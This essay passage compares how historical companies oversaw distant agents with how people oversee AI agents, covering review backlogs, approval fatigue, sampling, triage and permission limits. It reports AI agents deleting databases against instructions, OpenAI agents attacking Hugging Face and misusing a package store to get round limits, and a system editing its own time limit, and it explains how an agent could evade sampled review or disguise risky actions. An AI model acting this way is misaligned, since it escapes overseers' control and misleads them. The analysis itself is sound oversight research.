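OpenAI chose the dates that METR and Redwood would cover, 26 June to 13 July 2026. They agreed on seven questions, including one, requested by OpenAI, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs worked. The warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June came before the dates covered, so outsiders depend mainly on OpenAI's own report to learn about them. METR did not see that report before publication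 or check its claims.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, except for a general description of the scope and terms. OpenAI allowed METR to quote thirty passages of the models' original reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version of the report. METR paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. Except where METR noted otherwise in the report, it found that the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

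The choice of documents mattered at least as much as the cuts. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and added a much broader set of nearly 1,200, which changed their understanding considerably. They had taken a recurring word in the messages for a stage in one of the agents' projects, a mistake they could have made even if everything in the earlier transcripts was accurate. On their third visit they learned that the word was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work.

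OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose the dates, helped choose the questions, picked the first documents and could strike out passages, which is an obvious objection to the exercise. METR nevertheless considers it very valuable to bring in independent researchers early. It calls the exercise "an excellent precedent" and praises OpenAI's staff for answering questions and finding more data. METR stands by its conclusions, but it admits a conflict: the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting anyone in, and this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and cuts.

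METR deserves credit for that admission, and the findings are not flattering to OpenAI. The report is probably reliable on the questions METR was allowed to answer. The greater risk comes from the questions METR could not ask. The report does not discuss OpenAI's safeguards, and a reader may take that to mean there was nothing to find.

Hugging Face's own logs recorded the attack from the receiving end, and OpenAI did not control them, so outsiders had something to compare with OpenAI's version. But the logs could not show whose agents were responsible or why they attacked, and a company that has just suffered a break-in has an incentive to reassure its customers. OpenAI's transcripts could fill in the motive. Many people harmed by an agent have no record of their own. When a pricing program slightly overcharges shoppers, for example, the only detailed account may be the seller's.

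## What happens when more reports arrive than anyone can read?

Even an accurate report doesn't help a principal until somebody reads it. The East India Company's governments sent home more than the Directors could read, and someone overseeing an AI agent can fall behind within minutes of starting it.

### The size of the mail

The surviving letters of the Company and the Board of Control fill 1,655 volumes, according to The National Archives' *East India Company General Correspondence*. Of these, 1,112 hold correspondence with India from 1703 to 1858. Geber estimates in *The East India Company and Southern Africa* that all the two bodies' records together take up about six kilometres.

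The mail grew quickly while the Company was conquering India. According to Philips, the dispatches sent and received came to 4,688 large pages in 1793 and 11,218 in 1812, about 2.4 times as many. By 1830 the correspondence had doubled again. Over roughly the same period, the office staff at East India House only doubled, from about 150 in 1784 to nearly 300 in 1833, and many of them dealt with trade.

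Those page counts leave out much of the reading. In 1852 the Company's Secretary, James Cosmo Melvill, said that each dispatch from India came with a collection of papers, including the earlier letters on the subject and the local government's proceedings. The replies were bulky too. A parliamentary committee heard in 1832 that the Company had sent the Board 7,978 official drafts between 1793 and 1830, or about four a week. William Thornton, a colleague of John Stuart Mill's, recalled that a year's outgoing dispatches filled about ten volumes, each five or six inches thick.

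All of this was supposed to pass through the Court of Directors. About 19 Directors usually attended, and they normally took forty or fifty votes at a meeting. Even if a meeting lasted six hours, that left seven to nine minutes for each decision.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose an office receives five dispatches a week and can answer four. After a year it has 52 unanswered dispatches, and a new one waits 13 weeks for its turn. After ten years it has 520, and the wait is two and a half years.

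backlog = (arrivals per week − answers per week) × number of weeks

The backlog grows for as long as more dispatches arrive than the office can answer. If the office hires a clerk after ten years and can then answer five a week, the backlog stops growing, but the 520 dispatches are still there and every new one waits two years. If it could answer six a week, it would need another ten years to clear the backlog.

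The Company's backlog began to build up in 1791, when Henry Dundas, who ran the Board of Control, was too busy to keep up. By 1807 the correspondence was two years behind. A small shortfall could have caused this. An office that answers letters in order, and answers seven for every eight that arrive, would seem to be nearly keeping up in any single month but would be two years behind after sixteen years.

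The earlier estimate of 17 to 22 months for the review cycle under sail left out the time a letter spent waiting its turn. If the two years came on top of the usual drafting time, the cycle in 1807 lasted at least about three and a half years. A governor who made one important decision a week would have made some 180 to 200 before London's answer to the first took effect.

Slow transmission and scarce attention therefore cause different kinds of delay. A long voyage delays every letter by about the same number of months, while a shortage of readers causes longer delays each year as unanswered letters accumulate. Faster ships would have brought each letter to London sooner, but the office would still have received five a week and answered four. If quicker mail had encouraged people to write more often, the backlog would have grown faster.

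An office also needs some spare capacity, because letters do not arrive evenly. In the standard model of a queue, where arrivals are random and some items take much longer than others, the average time from a letter's arrival to its answer is:

average time = 1 ÷ (capacity per week − arrivals per week)

An office that can answer ten letters a week takes an average of half a week to reply to a letter if eight arrive each week, one week if nine arrive, and ten weeks if an average of 9.9 arrive. Trying to keep every clerk busy all the time therefore causes long delays.

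Mill's own work shows how spare capacity helps clear a backlog. He took more than three months' leave in 1836 and came back to a pile of arrears. In June 1837 he wrote to the historian Thomas Carlyle that he had cleared them, that his work came "in fits", and that he was using the gap to write his book on logic. Without spare office hours like the ones he spent on philosophy, he would never have caught up.

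Parliament had tried to speed things up with a law in 1784 that gave the Board fourteen days to return a draft. This proved too short, so Dundas had the Company's Chairmen send an unofficial copy first, which the Board could keep for months because no deadline applied to it. The Board could then easily return the official draft within the fortnight, but the delay had moved to the unofficial stage.

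### Who wrote London's opinions

When principals have no time to form an opinion, the person who drafts one for them gains power. Until 1804 Samuel Johnson, the Company's Examiner of Indian Correspondence, prepared nearly all the replies to India with the help of five clerks. Wellesley's activities in India then produced more letters than Johnson could handle, and the Directors divided up the work, but the military correspondence was still two years behind in 1813.

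Hiring more clerks was not enough, because the work needed people who could follow an argument about land tax or a treaty and answer it well. From 1809 the Directors recruited outsiders to positions above their existing staff. In 1819 they appointed James Mill, who had recently published a history of British India, along with the novelist Thomas Love Peacock and a retired Bengal judge, Edward Strachey. Mill's son John Stuart joined in 1823, aged 17, and drafted ten dispatches the next year under his father's supervision.

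By 1858 John Stuart Mill had drafted 1,713 dispatches for the East India Company, most of them about relations with Indian princes. In 1844 he wrote 88, which filled about 2,120 pages in a copyist's large handwriting.

People disputed even then how much these men decided. Johnson told a committee of shareholders in 1813 that he wrote the political replies without any particular direction, and that the Chairmen rarely instructed him beforehand. James Cobb, another senior official, told the committee that the Chairmen generally supplied the leading ideas on important points, and several Chairmen said they supervised the drafting themselves. Each of them had some reason to exaggerate his own role.

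Mill told the Lords in 1852 that the Board changed the substance of the Company's drafts less than one time in a hundred. Martin Moir, who introduces Mill's *Writings on India*, made several spot checks that suggest the Board altered most of Mill's political drafts, though often only slightly. Mill also said that the Chairmen seldom sent up a draft they knew the Board's President would oppose. We therefore can't tell from the approval rate alone whether the Board approved so much because the Company had already guessed what it wanted or because nobody there had time to object.

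The Colonial Office depended even more on one reader. James Stephen, its senior permanent official from 1836 to 1847, read the incoming dispatches and wrote advice on them for six successive ministers. Critics called him "Mr Over-Secretary Stephen". In 1840 the politician Charles Buller complained that the "mother country" governing the colonists was an unknown clerk in a back room. A single hard-working reader can keep an office's decisions consistent and remember what it said five years ago, which a new minister cannot. But the office can then handle dispatches only as fast as he reads them, and the colonists had no way to vote Stephen out.

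### Approving an agent's requests

A letter from Bombay could lie in a cupboard for two years without stopping anyone in London from working. But an AI agent's request for permission usually holds up a task that the overseer wants finished, so she is under pressure to answer at once. The queue stays short because she spends less time on each request.

After the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face recovered 17,600 actions covering four and a half days of activity. A person who spent two minutes reading each one would need about 590 hours, or nearly fifteen working weeks.

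Mitchell and colleagues review research on what people do under this kind of pressure. In *automation bias*, people accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *anchoring*, they are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before making their own. The Directors were in a similar position when they received a finished draft from the Examiner's office, though they had a week to read the papers before the vote.

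Experienced software developers take shortcuts too when they oversee coding agents. They tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code which passes its tests is correct. Both assumptions save a lot of time and are probably right on most days, but they fail when the agent departs from the plan halfway through or when the tests don't cover the part that broke.

Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. If one request in twenty is dangerous, a reviewer soon sees one and has a reason to stay alert, but if only one in 2,000 is, she may approve requests for weeks before she sees the first. The more reliable agent will still usually do less harm, but her review gives a company little protection against the rare dangerous request.

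This also makes approval rates hard to interpret. If only one request in 2,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.95% of requests, and somebody who clicks yes without reading approves 100%. A company could check whether its reviewers are paying attention by slipping in harmless requests that look dangerous and counting how many they stop. Airport security does something similar when it adds images of weapons to X-rays of luggage.

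Reviewers may also get worse at the job. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is less prepared to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening with AI agents. They cite studies in which people who relied on AI did less critical thinking, and developers who felt remote from the code they had to review. People who oversee agents probably lose some skill, but we can't tell from this evidence how quickly, because much of it comes from chatbots and older kinds of automation, and some of it is preliminary.

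A Director of the East India Company served about twelve years on lesser committees before he reached the one that revised the dispatches, so anything he had learned by working in India was probably out of date by then. The share of Directors who had lived there at all fell from two thirds in the 1790s to half in 1832.

Companies that sell agents often present the user as the safeguard. When OpenAI announced an agent for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would ask before consequential actions and they could interrupt it. Passi and Singh object that a pause button helps only users who can tell when to press it. Users also need to know what the agent can and cannot do, see what it is doing, and have real control over it. Without these, their main role is to take the blame when things go wrong.

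Approval prompts can be useful when there are few of them. A person who gets only three in a day has a good chance of stopping a mistaken payment or deletion, but if the same person gets three hundred, they have to choose which ones to leave unread.

### Sampling, summaries and triage

*Sampling* means reading a random selection in full. If each harmful act has the same chance *p* of being in the selection, the chance of seeing at least one of *k* harmful acts is:

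chance of seeing one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An overseer who reads a random 5% of an agent's actions has a 92% chance of seeing at least one instance of something it did fifty times, but only a 5% chance of seeing something it did once. Sampling would therefore probably catch a habit such as the private trade of the Dutch company's servants, provided the records showed it, but would almost certainly miss a single command that deleted a database.

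The selection also has to be random. If the agent can predict which actions someone will read, it can behave well only in those, and if it chooses the sample itself, the review is worthless.

*Summaries* cover every report, but only briefly. The Company's staff wrote an abstract of each dispatch, which let Directors follow far more business than they could have read in full. But a Director who relied on an abstract would miss anything the clerk had thought unimportant.

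Scientists know this problem from their own papers. Passi and Singh did fieldwork with a team of biologists and computer scientists who test AI agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. They note that a paper may say only that the researchers "removed outliers", which can cover several debatable decisions about which measurements to throw away. Some of the agents appeared to have completed a task, but closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data.

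Passi and Singh also describe a 2024 case in which the company Sakana AI was testing a system that ran scientific experiments. When some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. A summary reading "experiment completed" would have been true but would have left out the attempt to change the limit, which the system's overseers needed to know about.

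With little extra reading, an overseer can combine the two methods by picking a few summaries at random, reading the full record behind each, and counting how often the summary left out something she would have acted on. From that count she can judge how far to trust the other summaries, though she still won't know what they omitted. This works equally well whether a clerk or an AI reviewer wrote the summaries.

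*Triage* means sorting reports by urgency and reading the urgent ones first. The Company normally answered letters in turn, though its Chairmen could take some earlier. By 1852, according to Melvill, London often took important questions out of turn, and India could have an answer within six months of asking.

Triage changes which dispatches wait, but not how many. Suppose two of the five weekly dispatches are urgent and the office can still answer only four. It answers the urgent ones at once and has time for only two of the other three, so the backlog still grows by one a week, but now consists entirely of ordinary business. If the number of urgent dispatches rises to four a week, the office never answers an ordinary one. A governor could then avoid attention by making his letter look dull, and an agent could do the same by describing a risky deletion as tidying up.

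Whoever sorts the reports also has to decide which are urgent. Putting the most important first can be a mistake, because it may be too late to change what they describe. Mill told the Lords that London could set aside very few acts of the Indian government once they were done. It could still stop financial abuses when it detected them, cancel an improper appointment, control salaries, or correct an injustice to an individual. For everything else, it could mostly just comment and hope for better conduct next time.

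By that reasoning, a clerk with one free hour should sometimes have opened the letter about a dubious appointment before the one about a war that had already ended. The war mattered far more, but reading about it an hour later would have changed nothing. An overseer of AI agents could likewise sort alerts by how much time is left to reverse each action. The overseer would then review a deletion that takes effect in two hours before a larger one that is already final, unless the agent behind the larger one is still running.

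## Can permission be settled in advance?

Some requests will always reach the overseer too late, so the overseer can decide in advance what the agent may do without asking. London tried this with standing orders to its governors. A company does it when it gives an AI agent a password that opens only some of its systems.

It is hard to draw the line between what an agent may and may not do. Suppose London forbids a governor to send troops across a certain river. The order is clear, but it also stops him from rescuing a British garrison on the far bank, a case nobody in London had foreseen. If London instead lets him cross whenever the colony's safety requires it, he can rescue the garrison, but he can also conquer a neighboring kingdom and justify it by reporting that the kingdom was dangerous.

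### How much discretion to allow

The economist Bengt Holmström gave the problem its usual form in *On The Theory of Delegation*. The principal cannot check the facts that matter and does not pay the agent by results. She can only decide which choices to allow, and the agent then picks the one he likes best.

Suppose a governor decides how much to spend on defending a frontier. The right sum depends on a threat that only he can judge. London knows only that it lies between nothing and £100,000, with every amount equally likely. The governor likes soldiers and always wants to spend £20,000 more than London would if it knew the threat. London's loss is the square of the error, measured in units of £10,000, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

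With a free hand, the governor overspends by two units every time, so the loss is 4. If London orders him to spend exactly £50,000, the loss averages about 8.3, because his knowledge goes to waste. The best rule lets him choose any sum up to £80,000, which brings the average loss down to about 2.9. This limit makes a difference only when the right sum is above £60,000. In those cases the right sum averages £80,000, so the limit is right on average. In general:

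limit = largest sum that could be right − the agent's usual excess

A governor who wanted to spend only £5,000 too much would get a limit of £95,000. One who wanted to spend £50,000 too much would get a limit of £50,000 and always spend all of it, so London could just as well order him to spend that amount. The limit also depends on what London already knows. If it knew that the right sum lay between £30,000 and £70,000, a governor who wanted to spend £20,000 too much would get a limit of £50,000 and again always spend all of it. A principal should therefore give an agent more discretion the closer his aims are to hers and the more he knows that she does not.

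In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) add that an agent tries harder to find a good plan if nobody can overrule him. Suppose the principal's favourite plan is worth £100,000 to her, and the agent's favourite is worth £60,000 to her on average. She has a 10% chance of learning enough to choose for herself. If she keeps the right to decide, the agent finds a plan half the time, and she can expect 0.1 × 100,000 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 60,000, or £37,000. If she gives up that right and he then finds a plan 70% of the time, she can expect 0.7 × 60,000 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 100,000, or £45,000. But if her chance of learning enough were 60%, she could expect £72,000 by keeping the right and £60,000 by giving it up. There is no obvious reason why an AI agent would work less hard because someone might overrule it, so this argument for giving up control is weaker for software.

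Aghion and Tirole also describe a compromise in which the agent acts without asking and the principal can reverse his decision at a cost. If a reversal costs £10,000, the principal will let a £5,000 mistake stand and undo a £30,000 one. For a distant principal, though, the cost often rises until reversal is no longer possible, and the agent can then in effect do as he likes.

### The emergency exception

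In these models the agent cannot exceed his limit, but a real governor could spend £90,000 and explain it afterwards, often by citing his orders.

In 1773 Parliament required the Company's governments at Bombay and Madras to get Calcutta's consent before starting a war, except in emergencies when waiting for an answer would be dangerous. The 1784 Act that declared against conquest had a similar exception for when an enemy was preparing for war. Both exceptions were reasonable, since a government under attack could not wait for a letter, but they let the government that wanted to fight decide whether the danger was real.

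Bombay's government seized the island of Salsette from the Marathas in December 1774, saying that the Portuguese were about to take it. The following March it promised troops to a man who claimed the Maratha leadership. Calcutta condemned the war as unauthorised, but the Directors in London later approved of what Bombay had done.

Better drafting probably could not have solved this. An emergency exception is useful when the agent learns of a danger long before the principal does, but that delay also prevents the principal from checking the agent's claim. She can limit what the agent may do in an emergency instead of relying on his judgment that there is one. Parliament could have let Bombay defend its own territory without permission, but not take anyone else's. It would then have mattered less whether the Portuguese were really coming. If Bombay had taken Salsette anyway, enforcing the rule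 would still have required a principal willing to hand it back.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Share-trading firms have had to set permissions for programs that act far faster than any supervisor. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, had set too few limits. On 1 August 2012 a software fault lasted 45 minutes and cost it more than $460 million. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, gives the fullest account. Knight settled without admitting or denying the regulator's findings.

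The fault was in a router, a program that took customers' orders and split them into smaller ones for the exchanges. The router still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares the router had already traded. After that, the old function could no longer tell when an order was complete, but nobody retested it.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on the old function. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server therefore ran the old function and kept buying and selling long after it had filled each order. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made about 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, slightly more than half in shares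 it had bought and the rest in shares it had sold short.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled", referring to the old function. This warning gave staff almost an hour and a half to find the problem before the market opened at 9:30. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them.

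Senior staff noticed at the opening that positions were piling up in one account. Knight had given that account a limit of $2 million, which the router would have exceeded in less than a second at that morning's average pace. Staff were supposed to know the limit, but the screen they used to watch the account did not display it, and Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order.

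The firm also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers then began to run the old function too.

The router had no aims of its own and hid nothing. Knight's staff could also watch events as they happened, which overseers in London never could, but they still could not stop the router in time.

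### Limits that a program can check

An automated pre-trade limit is a check between the trading program and the exchange. Before an order leaves the firm, a simpler program checks its price and size, whether it duplicates recent orders, and how much the firm would have at stake if the order went through. If any of these exceeds a preset limit, the program blocks the order. Comparing outgoing orders with incoming customer orders could have stopped Knight's router.

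US brokers had been required to have such controls since July 2011. The SEC (2013) called the Knight case the first it had brought under the rule when it announced the settlement, which included a $12 million penalty. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group, so it knew how to build one. Its compliance staff had mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router went wrong.

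US exchanges suspend all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. The halt gives people time to review what their trading programs have done. It would not have stopped Knight, whose trades moved 37 companies' share prices by more than 10% without moving the market as a whole.

These controls suit trading because a program can measure prices, quantities and dollars immediately, without interpreting anything. It can also add them up, so a firm can limit its total exposure as well as the size of each order. No comparable number shows whether a trade is wise or whether a neighbouring state is preparing for war.

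Even a measurable limit covers only what its designer chose to measure. Knight had a control that kept an order's price within 9.5% of the best price in the market. It did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened, for use in the opening auction. It would also have let through any number of unwanted trades at normal prices.

### Permissions for AI agents

Developers of AI agents have borrowed much from this kind of engineering. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts *least privilege* first among ten principles for managing agents. An agent should have only the access its current task requires, and should lose it when the task changes.

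The simplest way to do this is to issue narrow credentials. The key the PocketOS agent found gave it access to the company's whole hosting account, but a read-only key would not have let it delete data. A company can also give the agent a list of allowed actions and block everything else. This is safer than listing forbidden actions, because actions nobody thought of stay blocked.

Running the agent in a separate environment limits the damage from whatever it can still do. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on its coding agent, Claude Code, which found that such an environment needs one barrier to keep the agent away from sensitive files and another to control its network access. If either is missing, an agent that an attacker has taken over can use the unrestricted access to get around the remaining barrier. OpenAI's coding agent Codex starts with network access off and can edit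 files only in its own workspace.

Spending caps work like Knight's missing limit. Suppose a shop lets an agent refund customers up to $50 at a time. An agent that made one mistaken refund a minute would give away $72,000 a day without ever breaking the rule. If the shop also caps total refunds at $1,000 a day and someone checks them every week, the most it can lose before the check is $7,000:

largest loss before review = cap per day × days until review

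A shop that checks only once a month would have to cut the daily cap to about $230 to keep the same maximum loss. Slower oversight requires a tighter cap, which delays more genuine refunds.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) combines such rules into a *behavioral envelope*. The developer specifies beforehand which agents, tools and data the application may use, how they may interact, and where it must stop for a person. Separate software enforces the envelope while the agents run. Within it, the agents can decide how to do the task, so nobody has to script every step.

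A sensible envelope for a slow overseer would contain mainly acts she could still undo after her next review. The agent would queue everything else for approval and carry on with other work. The refund agent could look up orders, draft replies and pay small refunds without approval, but it would need approval for a large refund or a message to every customer. Singapore's official framework for AI agents similarly recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything else the user specifies.

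Reversibility cannot be the only test. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes five criteria for how much autonomy to allow AI models that write, defend and test software: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and adversarial exposure (roughly, whether an opponent could manipulate the agent). Ghanem intends the criteria to identify where agents should run unsupervised as well as where they should not. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws under a rule that forbade human help. A program that searches for flaws in a test copy does little harm if it makes a mistake.

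The criteria can conflict, most obviously in an emergency. If someone attacks a company's network at three in the morning, an agent that has to wait until nine for approval may be useless. But an instruction to "ask first unless it is urgent" would repeat Parliament's exception of 1773. The company can instead let the agent disconnect a server at any time, emergency or not, but never erase one. A false alarm would then interrupt service for a few hours. Even that could be too long for a hospital, so the list of permitted actions has to depend on what the server does.

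Bengio and colleagues also favour relaxing the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Delegation theory similarly advises giving more discretion to an agent whose aims are closer to those of the person delegating. But a good record is weak evidence about rare failures. An agent that fails in 0.3% of its actions has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 actions without a failure. If its owner then lets it take 10,000 actions between reviews, she can expect about 30 failures. The record also comes from tasks the agent was already trusted with, which were probably the less dangerous ones.

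### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, does not apply yet. In June 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for these systems. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into other products.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to interrupt a system with a stop button or something similar, and to disregard, override or reverse its output.

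Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mostly on what people use it for. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists common uses, and classifies an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk but one that writes and installs code as normally not. Most of the agents that have deleted company databases would therefore probably fall outside Article 14.

Even where it applies, the article is mainly about what a person can do while a system runs or after it has produced something. If someone at Knight had needed ten seconds to press a stop button, the router would have made another 15,000 trades. A right to reverse an output does not help if the output is an email a customer has already read. A provider might have to set limits beforehand to make the required oversight effective, but the duty to have a stop button does not specify which acts to block.

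Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the whole Act fits agents badly because it assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is on the market, and because its oversight rules are poorly matched to products whose appeal is that people don't have to supervise them. This is a fair criticism of the Act as a guide to designing agents, but a stop button is still worth having for an agent that takes an hour to do harm.

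### Ways round the limits

Unlike an order, a software limit works whether or not the agent understands it or agrees with it. Jason Lemkin had told the Replit agent to change nothing, but it deleted his database anyway. If its credentials had been read-only, the deletion command would have failed. Luo and Leon-Garcia put enforcement outside the agents for this reason, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* also recommends restricting an agent's privileges outside the model.

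But the limit has to cover every route to the forbidden act. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions did not cover the interface that the PocketOS agent used. Railway had left that gap by mistake, and the agent was not looking for it. A more capable agent may search for gaps, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026 when they turned the package store into a message board. OpenAI had given them access to the store but had not meant to allow that use.

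This makes it safer to take an ability away than to supervise its use. If an agent's environment contains no payment system, the agent cannot misuse one, but it also cannot pay a bill.

Permitted steps can also add up to something the principal would have forbidden. Suppose an agent may read customers' files and post on the company's website. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let it publish the files. With 100 permitted actions, there are 9,900 ways to do two different ones in order and 970,200 ways to do three, so nobody can check every sequence beforehand. A single rule can cover many sequences. For example, a company can block an agent that has opened a confidential file from messaging outsiders until a person has reviewed the message. Such rules catch only the kinds of combination somebody has thought of, and they also block many harmless messages.

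Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap. Their controls are for agents that malfunction, or that somebody has misused or taken over, and do not address an agent that works exactly as its engineers built it and competently pursues the wrong goal. Limits on access would still restrict such an agent, but it would have a reason to look for every way around them.

People also loosen limits, usually because the limits get in the way. An agent that asks for access ten times a day is annoying, and its user can often stop the requests by granting it full access. Huawei's cloud business warns people who run OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, against saving time by granting permissions with a single click. A company can prevent the person waiting for the agent to finish from widening its permissions, but that person then has to wait for someone else to approve the change.

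## Can punishment after the event restrain a distant agent?

No set of limits covers everything, so a principal still relies on the agent to hold back from some acts that nothing prevents. The threat of punishment can deter him if he expects to lose more by the act than he gains.

### How large the threat has to be

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of this calculation in 1968. With delay included, a threat deters an act if:

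penalty × chance of suffering it ÷ (1 + interest rate)^(years of delay) > gain

Suppose someone offers a Company servant in Bengal a bribe of £10,000. If London finds out and acts, he will lose £20,000, mostly income he could have made by staying in his post. He puts the chance of that at 60%, and he can earn 10% a year on his money. With a review cycle of 18 months, the threat is worth 20,000 × 0.6 ÷ 1.1^1.5, or about £10,400, so he narrowly refuses. By 1807, London's backlog had produced a cycle of three and a half years. With that delay, the same threat is worth about £8,600, and he takes the bribe.

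His chance to sail home weakens the threat more than the interest does. If he has a 50% chance of leaving India before the order arrives, the chance of punishment falls to 30%, and even with the shorter cycle the threat is worth only £5,200. London would need a penalty of about £38,500 to stop him, but its main penalty is dismissal, which has no effect on a man who has already resigned.

Delay also gives him time to repeat the offence, but London can dismiss him only once. The gain he weighs against the penalty is therefore everything he can take in one review cycle:

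total gain = gain per act × number of acts before the response

If he takes more bribes, somebody is more likely to report him. But even certain punishment 18 months later would be equivalent to losing only about £17,300 now, less than the value of two bribes. A principal with a high speed ratio may be unable to impose a large enough penalty to deter its agent.

### What the trading companies could take away

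The English East India Company paid its servants very little. Robert Clive started as a clerk in the 1740s on £5 a year, and the threat of losing so small a salary would not deter anyone from taking a large bribe. But a dismissed servant also stood to lose much of his private trade. Hejeebu concludes that private trade and dismissal together made the Company's contracts work, while salaries and the bonds servants signed beforehand served little purpose.

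In *Corruption and Malfeasance as a Catalyst for East India Company State-building, 1784-1858*, Choi (2016) reports that Hejeebu examined 561 surviving contracts from 1740 to 1813. Related work found dismissal rates as high as 8.8% in Bengal between 1700 and 1774. Dismissals were most frequent in the senior posts, whose holders probably had the most to lose. Servants therefore had good reason to believe the threat of dismissal, but the dismissals also show that the threat did not always work. Choi notes that this research concerns private trade, which the Company partly tolerated, and not fraud or embezzlement.

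Private trade may have helped in another way. Casas-Arce and Hejeebu, in *Job design and the benefits of private trade* (2004), argue that giving people discretion can strengthen their incentives when they care about their reputations, and can help an employer avoid hiring less able people.

The Company could also try to raise the chance of catching offenders. In July 1843 an English merchant ship ran aground at Bandar Abbas, on the Persian coast, and its captain reported that local men had robbed it. The Company suspected he might have stolen the goods himself. It took testimony from the captain, the crew and an assistant of the local sheikh, sent naval commanders to investigate, and kept the inquiry going for a year. Choi finds that the Company pursued some offenders even when this cost more than it could recover. Accepting that loss can make sense if it convinces other captains that London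 will check their stories.

Emily Erikson told Columbia Magazine that captains were trading privately by 1620, and that the Company dismissed and fined those it caught. Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, used records of 4,572 Company voyages between 1601 and 1833 and found that many captains went from port to port in Asia for their own profit when they should have been sailing home. Years could pass before the Company punished anyone. It also leased its ships, and for a long time the owners could sell the post of captain, which limited the Company's power to take it away. Edward Barlow, a first mate, had to swear an oath and sign a bond in 1682. He wrote "let their own consciences be the judge" of how others had kept theirs.

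The Directors complained constantly about late ships, and the fees for returning leased ships late may have taken as much as 36% of a season's profits. Yet the captains' detours connected Asian markets that had been largely separate, and Erikson and Bearman argue that the Company gained from this in the long run. Their findings can be reconciled with Hejeebu's, because the threat of dismissal could limit private trade on land without stopping it, and the Company had less to threaten captains with at sea.

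### Furs and slaves

The Hudson's Bay Company bought furs in northern Canada from 1670. Its managers could keep the best pelts for themselves and send London the poor ones. Hill lists countermeasures that included high salaries, oaths, bonds, strict accounts, and searches of all cargo in and out of the bay. Eventually the company hired almost entirely from Orkney, hoping that men who shared a culture would keep one another honest. *Covenant Servants* reports that it also allowed some private trapping and trading, with the proceeds split between the employee and either the company or the supply ship's captain.

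Historians had argued that letters took too long for chartered companies to control their managers. Carlos and Nicholas, in *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies* (1990), replied that the Hudson's Bay Company understood the problem and addressed it through contracts, controls and social life at the posts. In *Managing the Manager* (1993) they built a mathematical model of the managers' incentives, fitted it to the company's records and ran simulations. They concluded that the company "had control of its managers".

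Jones and Ville, two other economic historians, disagreed. They found "abundant evidence of persistent opportunism" in the histories of this and other trading companies, and mostly unsuccessful attempts to stop it. The simulation may show that cheating would not have been profitable, but it cannot settle the matter because it cannot reveal how many furs went unrecorded. Still, the claim that controls worked is more believable for this company than for most, because it dealt mainly in one product in one region, and its ships were easier to search when they all passed through the same bay.

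The Royal African Company, which traded in enslaved people, gold and ivory in West Africa, tried many of the same methods. Other people often guaranteed an agent's honesty for sums up to ten times his yearly salary. But disease killed so many agents that almost none renewed their two- or three-year contracts, so the prospect of a long career could not restrain them. Norton (2015), in *Principal Agent Relations and the Decline of the Royal African Company*, counts poor management of the staff in Africa among several causes of the company's failure. The company owed about £150,000 by 1692.

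Ann Carlos and Jamie Brown Kruse instead blame competition from other English traders, who ignored the company's monopoly and took its business. They argue that this would have ruined the company even if its agents had been honest. Norton thinks they leave out too much politics. If competition does explain the collapse, the collapse is weak evidence about whether the company's bonds worked. Either way, the agents' short careers would have weakened any threat of dismissal.

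### Governors' salaries

The Colonial Office, which ran most of the British Empire outside India, could have made dismissal costly by paying its governors more than they could earn elsewhere. Economists call this an *efficiency wage*. Suppose a governor gets an extra £500 a year, expects to serve for another 20 years, and discounts future income at 5% a year. The extra pay is worth about £6,230 to him today. If he is dismissed two years after his offence, he collects about £930 of that value before then and loses the remaining £5,300. With only five years left to serve, he would lose about £1,235.

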